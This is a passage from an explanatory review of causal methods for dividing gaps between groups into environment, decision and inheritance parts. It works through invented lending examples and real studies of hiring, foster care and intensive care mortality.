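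Triantafyllou and colleagues connect the split to blame. A clinician can be expected to foresee what a drug will do to a patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI system will respond afterwards. If the clinician isn't answerable for the AI's responses, the clinician's share of the blame in the sepsis case is 73.5%. Someone has to make this ethical judgement about what a person should foresee before the decomposition can be used to calculate the share. A similar judgement could apply to a bank that knew, or should have known, that its refusals would keep people in the low state.

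### From one action to a gap between groups

Four things would have to change before this method could explain a disparity between groups.

The cause would have to be group membership instead of a single action. The clinician's choice happens once and everything afterwards follows from it, whereas membership can affect the starting state and every decision, reward and change of state. The model would need to include membership in all of those mechanisms.

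The decisions' part would then need a narrower definition. Triantafyllou and colleagues count any change in later decisions, including changes caused only by a difference in the patient's state. In the invented bank, the corresponding calculation would keep z0's states and reward rule but give z0 as many loans as z1, 0.64 per person instead of 0.44. This would raise the average reward by 0.40, whereas giving z0 only z1's lending policy would raise it by 0.24. The other 0.16 comes from loans that z1 gets because more of its members are in the high state, so the broader definition would again mix unequal treatment with inheritance.

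The part that passes through the state would also need to be divided. Whether a bad state came from the starting condition or the course of the disease matters little for a patient, but for a group the same distinction separates inheritance from an unfair environment. Triantafyllou and colleagues divide this part among time steps and find that, in the sepsis case, the patient's state at step 13 matters most. But their score measures how much knowing each state would reduce uncertainty about the effect, so it would identify when a disparity became predictable but not which mechanism produced it.

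Finally, the method explains one recorded case, so applying it to groups would mean averaging over many people. To explain a single case, it assumes noise monotonicity, meaning that the possible values of each variable can be ranked so that a higher draw of the background noise never leads to a lower-ranked value. Data on what happened can't confirm this assumption, but Triantafyllou and colleagues repeated the sepsis experiments with five other rankings and reached similar conclusions. The replacement method for groups doesn't need the assumption, since it uses only averages and frequencies, but it can't explain an individual's case. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between estimating the effects of causes in advance and identifying the causes of something that has already happened.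 If decisions account for 24% of the average gap, they may account for a different share of a particular borrower's loss. A low-state applicant whom the bank refused because of her group may have lost the full value of a loan, while a high-state applicant from the same group lost nothing through the bank's unequal policy.

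## Other ways to divide the gap

In the previous section's invented bank, z1's average reward is 0.92 higher than z0's. Replacing one mechanism at a time and averaging over the six orders attributes about 0.27 of this gap to the dynamics, 0.22 to the decisions and 0.42 to inheritance. Other researchers have divided gaps between groups by asking different questions, which lead to different splits of the same 0.92.

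The comparisons below use the same numbers. The high state is worth 1, and 60% of z1 and 40% of z0 are in it. A loan is worth 2.5 to z1 and 2 to z0, and z1 gets 0.64 loans per person while z0 gets 0.44.

### Comparing the bank with one that never lends

*A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, by Jacob Lear and Lu Zhang, starts from the change in people's qualifications, such as their credit scores, over the whole period. A policy meets its fairness condition if the average total gain would be the same whether group membership were set to z1 or z0. Lear and Zhang explain a gap in gains by comparing the bank's actual policy with two hypothetical ones.

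The first is a bank that refuses everyone. Scores then change only through whatever happens to people without loans. The second is a hybrid that no bank could run. Each borrower's score follows the path it takes under the actual policy, but the analyst counts only the change that a refusal would have produced at each score along the way. If V is the expected total gain, the three policies divide it like this:

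V(actual) = [V(actual) − V(hybrid)] + [V(hybrid) − V(never lend)] + V(never lend)

The first bracket is the policy's direct effect, the second is its delayed effect, and the last term is what would happen if nobody were approved. Subtracting z0's version of each part from z1's gives the division of the gap. (The printed formulas for the first two parts contain a slip in the group labels that would make the direct part equal the whole gap. A later expression in the paper has the right version.)

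Suppose that without a loan, a score below 610 falls by 10 points a year and a higher score stays put, and that a loan adds 30 points to whatever would have happened otherwise. Two applicants, one from each group, start at 600. In the first year the bank lends only to the one from z1. In the second year it lends to anyone with at least 610. For the z1 borrower, the three policies give:

| Policy | Change in year 1 | Change in year 2 | Total gain |
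|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | +20 (600 to 620) | +30 (620 to 650) | +50 |
| Hybrid | −10 (a refusal at 600) | 0 (a refusal at 620) | −10 |
| Never lend | −10 (600 to 590) | −10 (590 to 580) | −20 |

Her direct effect is 60 points and her delayed effect is 10. The z0 applicant never gets a loan and loses 20 points, so both of his effects are zero. The gap of 70 points is therefore 60 direct and 10 delayed.

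In Lear and Zhang's definition, the direct part includes the benefit of every loan, early or late. The delayed part covers only the effect of a changed score on what happens without a loan, which here is the 10-point fall she avoided in the second year. Half of those 60 "direct" points come from the second loan. Most people would call that half a delayed effect, since she got the second loan only because the first one had raised her score.

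The direct part is also a poor measure of unequal treatment. Take the invented bank, using the year's reward as the gain. Without loans, z1 would average 0.6 and z0 would average 0.4, which accounts for 0.20 of the gap. The other 0.72 is direct, because loans add 0.64 × 2.5 = 1.60 to z1's average and 0.44 × 2 = 0.88 to z0's. The bank's unequal policy is only one reason for this difference. A loan is also worth less to z0, and fewer members of z0 are in the high state, where the bank lends more.

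Lear and Zhang call the never-lend part "spurious", meaning that the policy does not contribute to it. This part is unrelated to the spurious part of an observed gap discussed earlier, which comes from common causes of membership and reward. They assume that membership and qualifications have no common causes.

Lear and Zhang add a further term for differences that existed at the start. To estimate it, they add an imaginary year 0, in which both groups have the same mix of qualifications, and estimate the starting qualifications each person would have had as a member of each group. If gains are measured in plain points and z1 starts 40 points ahead on average, the term is 40. Adding it to a 70-point gap in later gains gives 110, the difference between the groups' final scores. The term includes only the head start itself, so any loans that z1 gets because of its head start still count towards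 the policy's direct effect.

### Training a lender to close the gap in gains

Lear and Zhang also trained simulated lenders with a variant of proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning method that improves a policy in small steps. Their lender maximises:

profit − a penalty for large changes to the policy − β × (gap in gains)²

The weight β sets how much profit the lender will give up to close the gap. Squaring the gap penalises a lead by either group. A second version adds a penalty for violating benefit fairness, which requires that people who would benefit equally from a loan have similar chances of getting one.

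The simulation extends D'Amour and colleagues' lending environment. A borrower moves up one credit level after repaying a loan and down one after defaulting. The level may also drift up or down by one, whatever the bank does. Lear and Zhang measure gains with the cube of the credit level, on the grounds that progress gets harder near the top. A move from level 4 to level 5 counts as 5³ − 4³ = 61, and one from level 1 to level 2 counts as 7. So if the bank lends to both groups alike and everyone repays, the group that started higher will record much larger gains, and the analyst will find a gap that wouldn't appear if gains were measured in plain credit levels.

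In the first two settings, z1 starts with higher credit levels, and the repayment chances come from real loan datasets, Home Credit and Lending Club. In the third, both groups start with the same distribution of credit levels, but z0's levels are more likely to drift down and less likely to drift up.

In all three settings, both versions of the lender ended with smaller gaps in gains than three comparison lenders. One pursued only profit, one also aimed for equal opportunity, and one tried to bring the groups' score distributions together. The version without benefit fairness was fairly competitive on profit, while the other tended to earn less. In the first two settings, where Lear and Zhang included the initial differences, their lenders also left the groups' final distributions closer together than the comparison lenders did.

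The third setting violates dynamics fairness because z0's credit worsens more than z1's after the same decision at the same level. Training can't change the never-lend part of the gap, because that part doesn't depend on the policy. A lender can close the total gap only by making the direct and delayed parts favour z0 by as much as the drift hurts it.

The direct part changed more than the delayed part during training, so Lear and Zhang conclude that training is better at reducing a policy's immediate effect than its delayed one. Some of this difference follows from their definitions, since the lender controls who gets each loan and the benefit of every loan counts as direct. Results varied widely between training runs, so they averaged over several.

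### How many loans, what they are worth and who gets them

Yu and Elwert, who treat group membership as a label and not as a cause, explain the observed gap through one yes-or-no treatment, such as a loan. Let A be 1 for people who get the loan and 0 for everyone else. Let R⁰ be a person's reward without the loan, and τ the amount the loan would add for that person. The average reward in a group is then:

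E[R] = E[R⁰] + E[A] × E[τ] + Cov(A, τ)

The covariance at the end is positive if the people who would gain most from a loan are more likely to get one. Subtracting z0's average from z1's gives four parts. In the table, E₁ and Cov₁ refer to z1, and E₀ and Cov₀ to z0.

| Part | Formula | In the invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | E₁[R⁰] − E₀[R⁰] | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20 |
| Prevalence | E₀[τ] × (E₁[A] − E₀[A]) | 2 × (0.64 − 0.44) = 0.40 |
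| Effect | E₁[A] × (E₁[τ] − E₀[τ]) | 0.64 × (2.5 − 2) = 0.32 |
| Selection | Cov₁(A, τ) − Cov₀(A, τ) | 0 |

The prevalence and effect terms add up to 0.72, which is Lear and Zhang's direct part. The selection term is zero because a loan is worth the same to everyone within a group.

The prevalence part, 0.40, is the same mixture of unequal treatment and inherited differences as in the previous section. A second version of Yu and Elwert's formula compares only people who share a chosen characteristic. If that characteristic is the state, prevalence falls to 0.24, and the other 0.16 becomes a separate part for the difference in states. Adding this 0.16 to the baseline gives 0.36 for inheritance, alongside 0.24 for decisions and 0.32 for the environment. These match the previous section's figures for replacing decisions first, then states, then dynamics. The match depends on the environment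 treating people without loans alike; otherwise, the baseline would include some of the environment's effect.

The selection part is new. Suppose half of each group would gain 4 from a loan and the other half nothing, and the bank lends to half of each group. In z1, the loan officers know their customers and lend to the people who would gain. In z0, the officers choose no better than at random. The average gain is 2 in z1 and 1 in z0. The whole gap is due to selection, because the groups get equally many loans and would benefit equally from them on average.

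If the records don't show who would benefit, the test for dynamics fairness could wrongly attribute this gap to the environment, much as in the earlier example of applicants with steady jobs. Yu and Elwert's method has the same problem, because it requires the records to include everything that affects both whether a person gets a loan and how that person fares.

Each part corresponds to a step in a sequence of reforms. First, the bank distributes each group's loans at random within that group, which removes selection. Then it raises z0's lending rate to z1's, still allocating loans at random, which removes prevalence. Finally, it stops lending, which removes the effect part and leaves the baseline. Some earlier methods went straight to the second step, so their estimates of the effect of equal lending rates also included the loss of any good targeting within z0.

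The last step makes the baseline depend on which decision the analyst labels as the treatment. If it is refusal instead of lending, the sequence ends with loans for everyone. The baseline in the invented bank then rises from 0.20 to 0.70, and the effect part falls from 0.32 to −0.18, while prevalence and selection don't change. So a large baseline isn't evidence that the bank matters little, and the same is true of Lear and Zhang's never-lend part.

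### College degrees and inherited income

Yu and Elwert applied the formula to 2,008 Americans who were aged 14 to 17 in 1979 and later finished high school. They compared people whose parents were in the top 40% by income with people whose parents were in the bottom 40%. The treatment was graduating from college by age 29, and the outcome was the person's income rank between ages 35 and 44.

The group from richer families ranked 21 percentiles higher on average. It also had many more graduates, 34% compared with 9%. The four parts were:

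| Part | Share of the 21-percentile gap |
|---|---|
| Baseline | nearly 90% |
| Prevalence | about 15% |
| Effect | not statistically significant |
| Selection | about −7% |

A degree raised income by 11 to 15 percentiles on average, with no clear difference between the groups. Equal graduation rates would close only about 3 percentiles of the 21-percentile gap, because most people in both groups didn't graduate and the groups' incomes would differ even if nobody had a degree.

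The selection part is negative, so selection narrowed the gap. Among people from poorer families, those who would gain most from a degree were more likely to get one, while the opposite held among people from richer families. Yu and Elwert suggest that poorer students go to college for the economic return and richer ones more because it is expected of them. The selection part was significant in the three machine-learning versions of the analysis but not in the one with conventional regression models, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the prevalence part. Reducing the prevalence part to zero would take an unmeasured confounder about three times as strong as students' own educational expectations, which were an especially strong measured confounder.

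Among people with similar scores on an aptitude test taken in 1980, the prevalence part shrank to between 3% and 6% of the gap. Whether the larger or the smaller figure is the right one depends on whether the differences in test scores are themselves something to remedy. (Anyone who wants to try the method on other data can use Yu (2025), in *cdgd*, a free package for the statistics program R.)

### What a cutoff adds

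Lenders often calculate a score and then use a cutoff to turn it into a yes or no. *Mind the Gap* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) examines how much of a gap in decisions comes from using the cutoff.

In their first example, a company has hired 49% of its female applicants and 51% of its male applicants. It trains a model on these records, with sex as the only input, and then hires everyone whose predicted chance of being hired is at least 50%. The model predicts 51% for every man and 49% for every woman, so the company hires all the men and none of the women, widening the gap from 2 percentage points to 100.

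The margin complement measures the change for each person. It is the decision, counted as 1 or 0, minus the score:

- for each man, 1 − 0.51 = 0.49
- for each woman, 0 − 0.49 = −0.49

The difference between these is 0.98, which is what the cutoff added to the original 0.02.

Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the same addition works separately for the direct, indirect and spurious effects of membership. They also prove that if the score is the best possible prediction and their standard fairness model holds, the effects on the score equal those on the outcome it predicts. In that case, the gap in decisions divides into a part already in that outcome and a part that the cutoff adds.

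The separate routes matter even when the total doesn't change. Suppose the invented bank's lending rates come from human loan officers, and the bank replaces the officers with a model that predicts their decisions and approves anyone with a score of at least 0.5. The officers approve 80% of high-state applicants but at most 40% of low-state ones, so the model approves everyone in the high state and nobody in the low state.

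| Effect of membership on lending | Officers' decisions | Added by the cutoff | Model's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Indirect, through the state | 0.08 | +0.12 | 0.20 |
| Total gap in loan rates | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

The cutoff eliminated the officers' unequal treatment of low-state applicants but more than doubled the effect of the groups' different states. These changes offset each other, so a bank that looked only at the total gap would conclude that the model had changed nothing.

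The part "already in the outcome" is not the same as inherited differences, since in this example it includes the 0.12 that the officers produced by treating the groups differently. If the bank retrains the model next year on the model's own decisions, every score will be 1 or 0. The margin complement will then be zero for everyone, and the whole gap will count as already in the outcome. After one round of retraining, the hiring company could present its 100-point gap as already in the outcome too. An auditor therefore needs the records from before the model came into use. A model that predicts repayment is less exposed to this problem because the bank doesn't decide who repays, although it only learns whether the people it lends to repay.

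Plečko and Bareinboim tried the method on three real datasets, with invented decisions for the model to make. In the Broward County data, race had no detectable direct effect on reoffending but directly affected the commercial risk score, and a 50% cutoff contributed to the gap along all three routes. In US census data on government employees, the cutoff added to a direct advantage for men in a hypothetical bonus scheme. In records from a Boston hospital, where the model chose which half of intensive-care patients to monitor most closely, the cutoff added to a direct advantage for white patients. The cutoff's effect was large for only a small minority of patients.

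They propose two standards for a route that a regulator considers legitimate. Under the weaker standard, decisions may reflect an existing difference in the outcome, but the cutoff may not add to or subtract from that difference. Under the stronger standard, the cutoff may change the difference by any amount.

### Gaps that change over time

A single number for a whole period can hide a gap that opens and then closes. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* divides the gap at every point in time, for outcomes measured as the time until an event, such as death in a hospital study or a first loan at a bank.

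The main difficulty is that many records end before the event happens, which statisticians call censoring. For example, if a patient is alive when data collection stops, the date of death is unknown. The method allows for these incomplete records when it estimates each person's chance of surviving past each day, given group membership, confounders and mediators. The analyst can then treat survival past a given day as an ordinary outcome and divide the gap for that day into direct, indirect and spurious parts.

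The paper applies this to 249,958 patients, 10,436 of them Indigenous, who were admitted to intensive care in 181 Australian hospitals between January 2023 and July 2024. Non-Indigenous patients' survival advantage grew during the first three weeks, then shrank, and after day 80 was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

The parts behind this small gap were large for a population in which fewer than 10% of patients died:

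- Indigenous patients arrived with more acute and chronic illness, which lowered their survival by almost 3 percentage points by day 50 and by more after that.
- They were also younger on average, which probably explains why the spurious part increasingly favoured them.
- The direct part favoured them too, and levelled off after about 50 days.

The method uses the patients' condition at admission and assumes that it doesn't change, so the direct part includes the effects of all later treatment decisions and anything else that happened after admission. It is therefore not a sign that hospitals treated Indigenous patients better. According to the paper, living in a remote area could also be a hidden confounder, because it may affect who is Indigenous in the data, how ill people are when they arrive and how they fare afterwards.

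The paper's second outcome, readmission to intensive care, is closer to the problem a bank would face. A patient who dies can't be readmitted, and the patients most likely to die are probably also the ones most likely to have needed readmission, so death, which ends the record, is related to readmission. The same problem would arise in a study of waiting times for a first loan if people stopped applying because they expected a refusal. The paper assumes several strengths for the link between death and readmission and reports the full range of results. Indigenous patients had more readmissions, and the gap grew over time, but the range was too wide to determine the size of each part of the gap.

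### Which method suits which question

The first row of the table is the split by source from the previous section. The cells show where each method puts "environment", "decisions" and "inheritance", which have the same meanings as before.

| Method | Environment | Decisions | Inheritance | Data needed | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing mechanisms one at a time | Dynamics part | Decisions part | States part | States, decisions and rewards, with both groups in every relevant combination | Which of the three sources produced the gap? |
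| Lear and Zhang | Never-lend part, plus any difference in what a loan is worth, which counts as direct | Direct and delayed parts | A separate term for the head start; its later effects are in the other parts | Repeated states and decisions, and a model of how states change after loans and refusals | How does a policy change people's qualifications over the years? |
| Yu and Elwert | Effect part and some of the baseline | Selection part and some of prevalence | The rest of the baseline and of prevalence | One yes-or-no treatment, one outcome, and all their common causes | How would the gap change if the bank distributed loans differently? |
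| Plečko and Bareinboim | Within the part already in the outcome | The cutoff's part; past decisions may be in the outcome | Within the part already in the outcome | Outcomes from before the model, its scores and cutoff, confounders and mediators | Does turning a score into a decision widen the gap? |
| *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* | Within the direct part | Decisions after the start are within the direct part | Mostly the indirect and spurious parts | Time of the event or of the last record, with confounders and mediators from the start | When does a gap appear, and along which routes? |

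## What studies of real populations show

Deng and colleagues tested their framework in simulators. The closest evidence about real people comes from economists and medical researchers, who have divided gaps in hiring, foster care and intensive care into parts. Some of these studies use random assignment, which ordinary loan records lack, but none set out to measure the framework's three sources.

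### Who counts as equally qualified

Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025), in *Systemic Discrimination*, study how discrimination in one decision carries over into others. For an employer, they distinguish three quantities:

- Direct discrimination is a difference in how the employer treats applicants from two groups who have identical files.
- Systemic discrimination is a difference that comes from the files, because other people's discrimination has made one group's files weaker.
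- Total discrimination is the whole difference in treatment between equally qualified members of the two groups.

The researcher has to define "equally qualified", and Bohren and colleagues call this definition the reference qualification. It describes people as they enter the part of the system under study, so differences that already exist at that point don't count as discrimination.

An example from Bohren and colleagues' October 2024 draft shows how much depends on this choice. A nurse writes up a patient's medical history, and a doctor reads it and decides whether to recommend a cancer test. Three economists study the doctor's recommendations:

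| Patients are equally qualified if they have the same | Result |
|---|---|
| File from the nurse | White patients get somewhat fewer recommendations |
| History to tell the nurse | White patients get slightly more |
| Actual cancer status | White patients get many more |

All three economists are right. The nurses describe white patients' histories in more serious language, and the doctor partly corrects for this, so a comparison of identical files makes her look biased against white patients. Black patients are also less likely to know whether their parents had cancer, because their families saw doctors less often. Only the third economist's measure includes this difference.

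This is the starting-date problem again. If the researcher treats everyone as equally qualified from the outset, the entire gap counts as discrimination.

The arithmetic is the same as replacing one mechanism at a time. Let μ(f, r) be the average decision when the employer applies the rule used for group r to the files of group f, among equally qualified people. Then:

total = μ(z1, z1) − μ(z0, z0)
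= [μ(z1, z1) − μ(z0, z1)] + [μ(z0, z1) − μ(z0, z0)]

The first bracket is systemic discrimination, because the rule is the same and only the files differ. The second is direct discrimination. Bohren and colleagues note that the order of the switches can matter here too.

### Auditing two rounds of hiring

An ordinary audit, in which researchers send out matched applications under different names, measures only direct discrimination. Bohren and colleagues' iterated audit also measures discrimination in an earlier decision and the effect of that decision on the later one. Adding up the results of two ordinary audits would miss this effect. For example, a small bias in awarding internships matters a great deal for later hiring if employers hire only former interns, but not at all if they ignore internships.

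In their first field experiment, they sent made-up applications to car-parts and car-sales firms, using names that suggested a white or a Black applicant. Some applicants had one previous job in the industry and the others had none. The October 2024 draft gives these callback rates:

| | White names | Black names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 points |
| One previous job | 31% | 27% | 4 points |

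An audit of experienced applicants alone would find the 4-point gap but miss the larger obstacle to getting experience. How much that obstacle matters later depends on the number of job openings. Systemic discrimination is largest when the number is moderate, because hardly anyone gets a first job when there are very few openings and almost everyone does when there are very many. Bohren and colleagues found that at the median of eight local openings, total discrimination in the second round was nearly double the direct part.

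That "nearly half" for the systemic part is sensitive to the order of replacement. To see this, suppose everyone applies for eight jobs in each round, and each application succeeds or fails independently. Hiring managers whom Bohren and colleagues surveyed said that 55% of callbacks to inexperienced applicants and 71% of callbacks to experienced ones lead to an offer. With these figures, 70% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants get a first job. Their chances of a job in the second round are:

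| Chance of having experience | Treatment in the second round | Chance of a job |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants' | White applicants' | 82% |
| White applicants' | Black applicants' | 71% |
| Black applicants' | White applicants' | 78% |
| Black applicants' | Black applicants' | 62% |

The total gap is 20 points. Giving Black applicants the same chance of experience as white applicants would close 9 of them, or 46% of the gap before rounding. If second-round employers already treated everyone alike, the difference in experience would account for only 4 points, or 20%. Bohren and colleagues conclude that reducing discrimination in first-round hiring would significantly reduce later disparities. It would also do so in this example, but ending discrimination in the second round alone would close 16 points.

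The callback rates are solid evidence because the researchers assigned the names at random. The systemic share is less certain because it also depends on the survey of 107 managers and a model of how people look for work.

### Recommendation letters

The second field experiment, also in the October 2024 draft, concerns jobs in science and technology. Bohren and colleagues gave a language model identical CVs with men's or women's names and had it write recommendation letters. They then asked 296 hiring managers to rate candidates with three kinds of application:

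- A: a man's name, with a letter written for a man
- B: a woman's name, with the same letter and the pronouns changed
- C: a woman's name, with a letter written for a woman

| Comparison | Meaning | Likelihood of hiring | Expected wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus C | Total | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| B minus C | Systemic | 26.6% | 42.7% |
| A minus B | Direct | 2.0% | −11.3% |

The figures are percentages of a standard deviation, and the last row is the difference between the other two. Almost all the disadvantage came from the letters, and Bohren and colleagues report that the direct gaps were statistically insignificant.

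Real referees write about different candidates, so comparing their letters would not have held qualifications equal. The language model's letters for men and women differed in ways similar to those earlier studies found in human letters, such as describing men as leaders more often. But the experiment measures the effect of these particular letters, so it can't show how much human referees contribute to the gap between men and women in actual hiring.

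The study also provides a real example of an incomplete state. Bohren and colleagues scored the letters on four features of their language, including leadership and ability, but almost all of the gap remained after they adjusted for the scores. An analyst who had the scores but not the letters would have concluded that the managers were discriminating directly, even though the managers had treated men and women with the same letter about equally.

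### When employers know about the earlier discrimination

In a different hiring experiment, reported in a December 2023 working paper, Bohren and colleagues based the applicants' work experience on an earlier audit, in which Black applicants for entry-level jobs had progressed less often than equally qualified white applicants. The experiment involved 208 hiring managers, according to its registration, *Systemic Discrimination Iterated Audit* (2023). The total gap was about 20% of a standard deviation, and the direct part was small and not statistically significant.

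The managers knew about the earlier discrimination before they rated anyone, yet the difference in experience still lowered the Black applicants' ratings. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because someone with more experience may do the job better, even if discrimination is the reason others have less.

A laboratory experiment in the same working paper removed that justification. The researchers randomly assigned workers to two groups, so the groups were equally productive by design, and then biased the performance signals in favour of one group. One set of participants saw the signals and assessed the workers. A second set saw only those assessments and made their own. Both sets were paid for accuracy and knew how the bias arose. The first set corrected for some of the bias, while the second made no statistically significant correction. A bank that tells its loan officers about past discrimination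 should therefore not assume they will allow for it.

Earlier decisions can also affect how much an employer knows about someone. In an online experiment in the October 2024 draft, recruiters chose 64% of the men and 36% of the women, although the groups had performed similarly. Hiring managers then saw a worker's test score only if a recruiter had chosen that worker. Among high scorers, managers hired men 24 percentage points more often than women. Of that gap, 15 points were direct and 9 were systemic. Among low scorers, the systemic part was −4 points. This was not statistically significant, but it is consistent with the idea that a missing score helps someone who did badly. An average over all the women would partly hide the harm to those with high scores.

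### Foster care decisions in Michigan

*Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) examines a real sequence of decisions. When someone phones a hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect, a screener decides whether the case needs an investigation. About 60% of calls go forward, according to the paper. An investigator then looks into the case, which may end with the child entering foster care.

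The reference qualification is the child's potential for future maltreatment if left at home. Comparing raw placement rates ignores any real difference in this risk, while adjusting for everything in the file can remove from the estimate any discrimination by earlier staff that shaped the file. The risk is hard to measure because nobody observes what would have happened at home to a child placed in foster care.

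Random assignment of staff helps to fill this gap. In an invented example, strict investigators place 60 of every 1,000 children, and 140 of those left at home are later maltreated. Lenient investigators place 30, and 160 of those left at home are later maltreated. Because assignment is random, the two sets of children are equally at risk on average, so leaving 30 more at home led to 20 more cases of maltreatment. If this trend continues in a straight line, an investigator who placed nobody would have 180 cases. The strict investigators therefore placed 40 of the 180 children at risk (22%) and 20 of the other 820 (2%). Repeating the calculation for another group lets researchers compare how often children with the same risk are placed. The result depends on extending the line beyond the data, but the extension is shorter when the most lenient investigators place very few children.

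In more than 200,000 allegations, calls about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for maltreatment. Baron and colleagues' working paper attributes up to 19% of this disparity to the screeners and the rest to the investigators, although, as in the hiring example, the shares can depend on which phase the analysis equalises first. *Racial Discrimination in Child Protection* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023), an earlier draft that started at the investigation, found a difference of 1.7 percentage points, or 50%, which implies placement rates of about 5.1% for Black children and 3.4% for white children.

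It is unclear which group the disparity harms. Baron and colleagues found the disparity mainly among children with a real potential for maltreatment, and suggest that the system may leave too many white children in dangerous homes. An analyst who coded every placement as a loss to the child would get the sign of the effect wrong for some children.

Both phases begin after someone has called the hotline, most often a teacher or a police officer. If these callers report Black families more readily, the 55% does not include that disparity. It could also distort the measure of risk, because an agency mostly learns about later maltreatment when somebody reports it. In *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024) point out that the race on record may also be wrong or may depend on the process under study. They develop tools to estimate how much misclassification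 changes the measured disparity.

### Deaths in intensive care

*An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (2025) divides differences in death rates among intensive care patients in Australia and the United States. It subtracts the minority group's death rate from the majority's, so a positive number means that more majority patients died. The parts, in percentage points, simply add up:

| | Australia: non-Indigenous minus Indigenous | US: white minus African-American |
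|---|---|---|
| Confounded (spurious) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Indirect | −2.7 | −1.3 |
| Direct | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Observed gap | −0.4 | 0.8 |

In both countries, the indirect part raises minority patients' death rate relative to the majority's, and the other two parts lower it. The total observed gaps still have opposite signs, so comparing only the totals would suggest that the two countries have opposite problems.

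The indirect part is the largest in each country, but it doesn't show who is responsible. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis*, the study of Australian patients over time discussed earlier, lists access to healthcare, chronic disease and preventive care as ways Indigenous status may affect how ill someone is on arrival. Some of these involve decisions by clinics and governments, while others may reflect housing, work or diet, and the 2.7 points combine them all.

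The direct part is harder to explain, because belonging to a minority seems to protect patients. Missing data on income and education probably do not explain this. Where such data exist, the majority is better off, so including them would be more likely to increase the apparent protection than to reduce it.

Differences in who reaches intensive care could produce the same result. For example, two types of patient might look equally ill on the record, but one has a 5% risk of death and the other 15%. If majority patients are evenly split between the types, 10% of them die. If poor access to family doctors brings more lower-risk minority patients into intensive care, so that they make up 60% of the minority group, 9% of that group die. The direct effect is then one percentage point in the minority's favour, as large as the American figure, even though the hospital treats everyone alike and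 the difference comes from worse care beforehand.

### Earlier institutions or the environment?

| Study | Current decision | Earlier institutions | Other inherited differences | Environment's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounds of hiring | Measured | Only first-round employers | Held equal | Assumed equal |
| Recommendation letters | Measured | Only the letters | Held equal | Not included |
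| Michigan foster care | Investigators | Only the screeners | Risk held equal | Not measured |
| Intensive care | In the direct part | Mostly in the indirect part | In the indirect and confounded parts | Mixed with the other sources |

The first three studies can separate one institution's decisions from another's, but none of the four isolates the environment's response. Fictitious job applicants can't show what happens to people in the year after a refusal, and the Michigan study uses what would happen at home to define which children are comparable. The intensive care studies follow real people, but anything that happened to them before admission is either reflected in their condition on arrival or missing from the records.

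Other studies that use Bohren and colleagues' definitions don't fill the gap. According to the October 2024 draft, systemic discrimination accounts for 75% of a racial difference in home values and about two thirds of an income gap between US-born and foreign-born academics, whereas a disparity in evictions is probably direct. Each study chose its own set of institutions, so the percentages aren't comparable. (The Yu and Elwert study of college graduates has a related limit, since its large baseline part combines everything that affects income apart from the degree.)

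One laboratory experiment in the December 2023 working paper comes closer. Two companies paid participants according to a noisy measure of their effort, and one company paid a randomly chosen group less for the same effort. Members of that group expected this and worked less, so the other company, which treated everyone alike, ended up paying them less too. Because the group was chosen at random, the experiment shows that the first company's policy caused the difference. In the second company's records, one group would seem to work less under the same pay rule. An analyst with only those records could easily mistake the first company's discrimination for an unfair environment or a difference in character.

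The Michigan data might allow a more direct test. Because chance partly determines which investigator a family gets, researchers could estimate the effect of foster care on later outcomes separately for Black and white children. A difference between the two effects would be evidence that the environment responds differently to the same decision. But the estimates would cover only children whose placement depends on which investigator they get. If investigators place Black children in foster care at a lower level of risk, the Black children in this group will be safer at home than the white children and have less to gain from leaving. Foster care would then appear to help them less, even if the environment responded to both groups in the same way.

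## Choosing a fairness criterion from the split

An audit may find that the environment treats the groups differently, or that one group started behind, but the bank still has to choose among equal decisions, equal states and equal returns. The split helps mainly by determining which of these can hold at the same time.

### The four cases

In the two-year toy bank from earlier, one unit of credit a year keeps z1 at level 3 and gives it a return of 7.6. In the unfair environment, z0 gets one point less every year. z0 starts at level 2 with an inherited gap and at level 3 without one. The table gives z0's return under each criterion, with its credit in years 1 and 2 in brackets.

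| Environment | Inherited gap | Equal decisions | Equal states | Equal returns | What can hold together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | No | 7.6 (1, 1) | 7.6 (1, 1) | 7.6 (1, 1) | All three, from the start |
| Fair | Yes | 5.7 (1, 1) | 7.6 (2, 1) | 7.6 (2, 1) | All three, from year 2 |
| Unfair | No | 5.7 (1, 1) | 5.7 (1, 1) | 7.6 (2, 1) | Equal decisions and states from the start, or equal decisions and returns from year 2 |
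| Unfair | Yes | 3.8 (1, 1) | 5.7 (2, 1) | 7.6 (3, 1) | Equal decisions with either equal states or equal returns, from year 2 |

Deng and colleagues advise that in a fair environment, the decision-maker should treat the groups as similarly as possible, and identically once their states are close enough, as defined by domain experts. In an unfair environment, they consider a compensatory policy justified if the aim is equal long-run well-being.

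Compensation looks like a one-off in the unfair rows because the environment in the toy takes away reward. Once z0 reaches level 4, one unit of credit a year is enough to keep the returns equal. If the environment instead lowered z0 by one level a year, z0 would need two units every year from the second year on just to keep its reward at 4. How long compensation has to last therefore depends on whether the direct effect is on the reward or on the next state.

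"Equal decisions" is also ambiguous, because it can mean equal amounts or an equal rule. A bank could give everyone one unit of credit, plus an extra unit for each level they are below 3. The rule would be the same for everybody, but z0 would get more credit while it was behind. In a fair environment, this closes an inherited gap without using group membership. Deng and colleagues compare the decisions themselves, which are amounts of resources in their Allocation simulation and loan thresholds in Lending, so the criterion requires equal amounts in Allocation and an equal rule in Lending.

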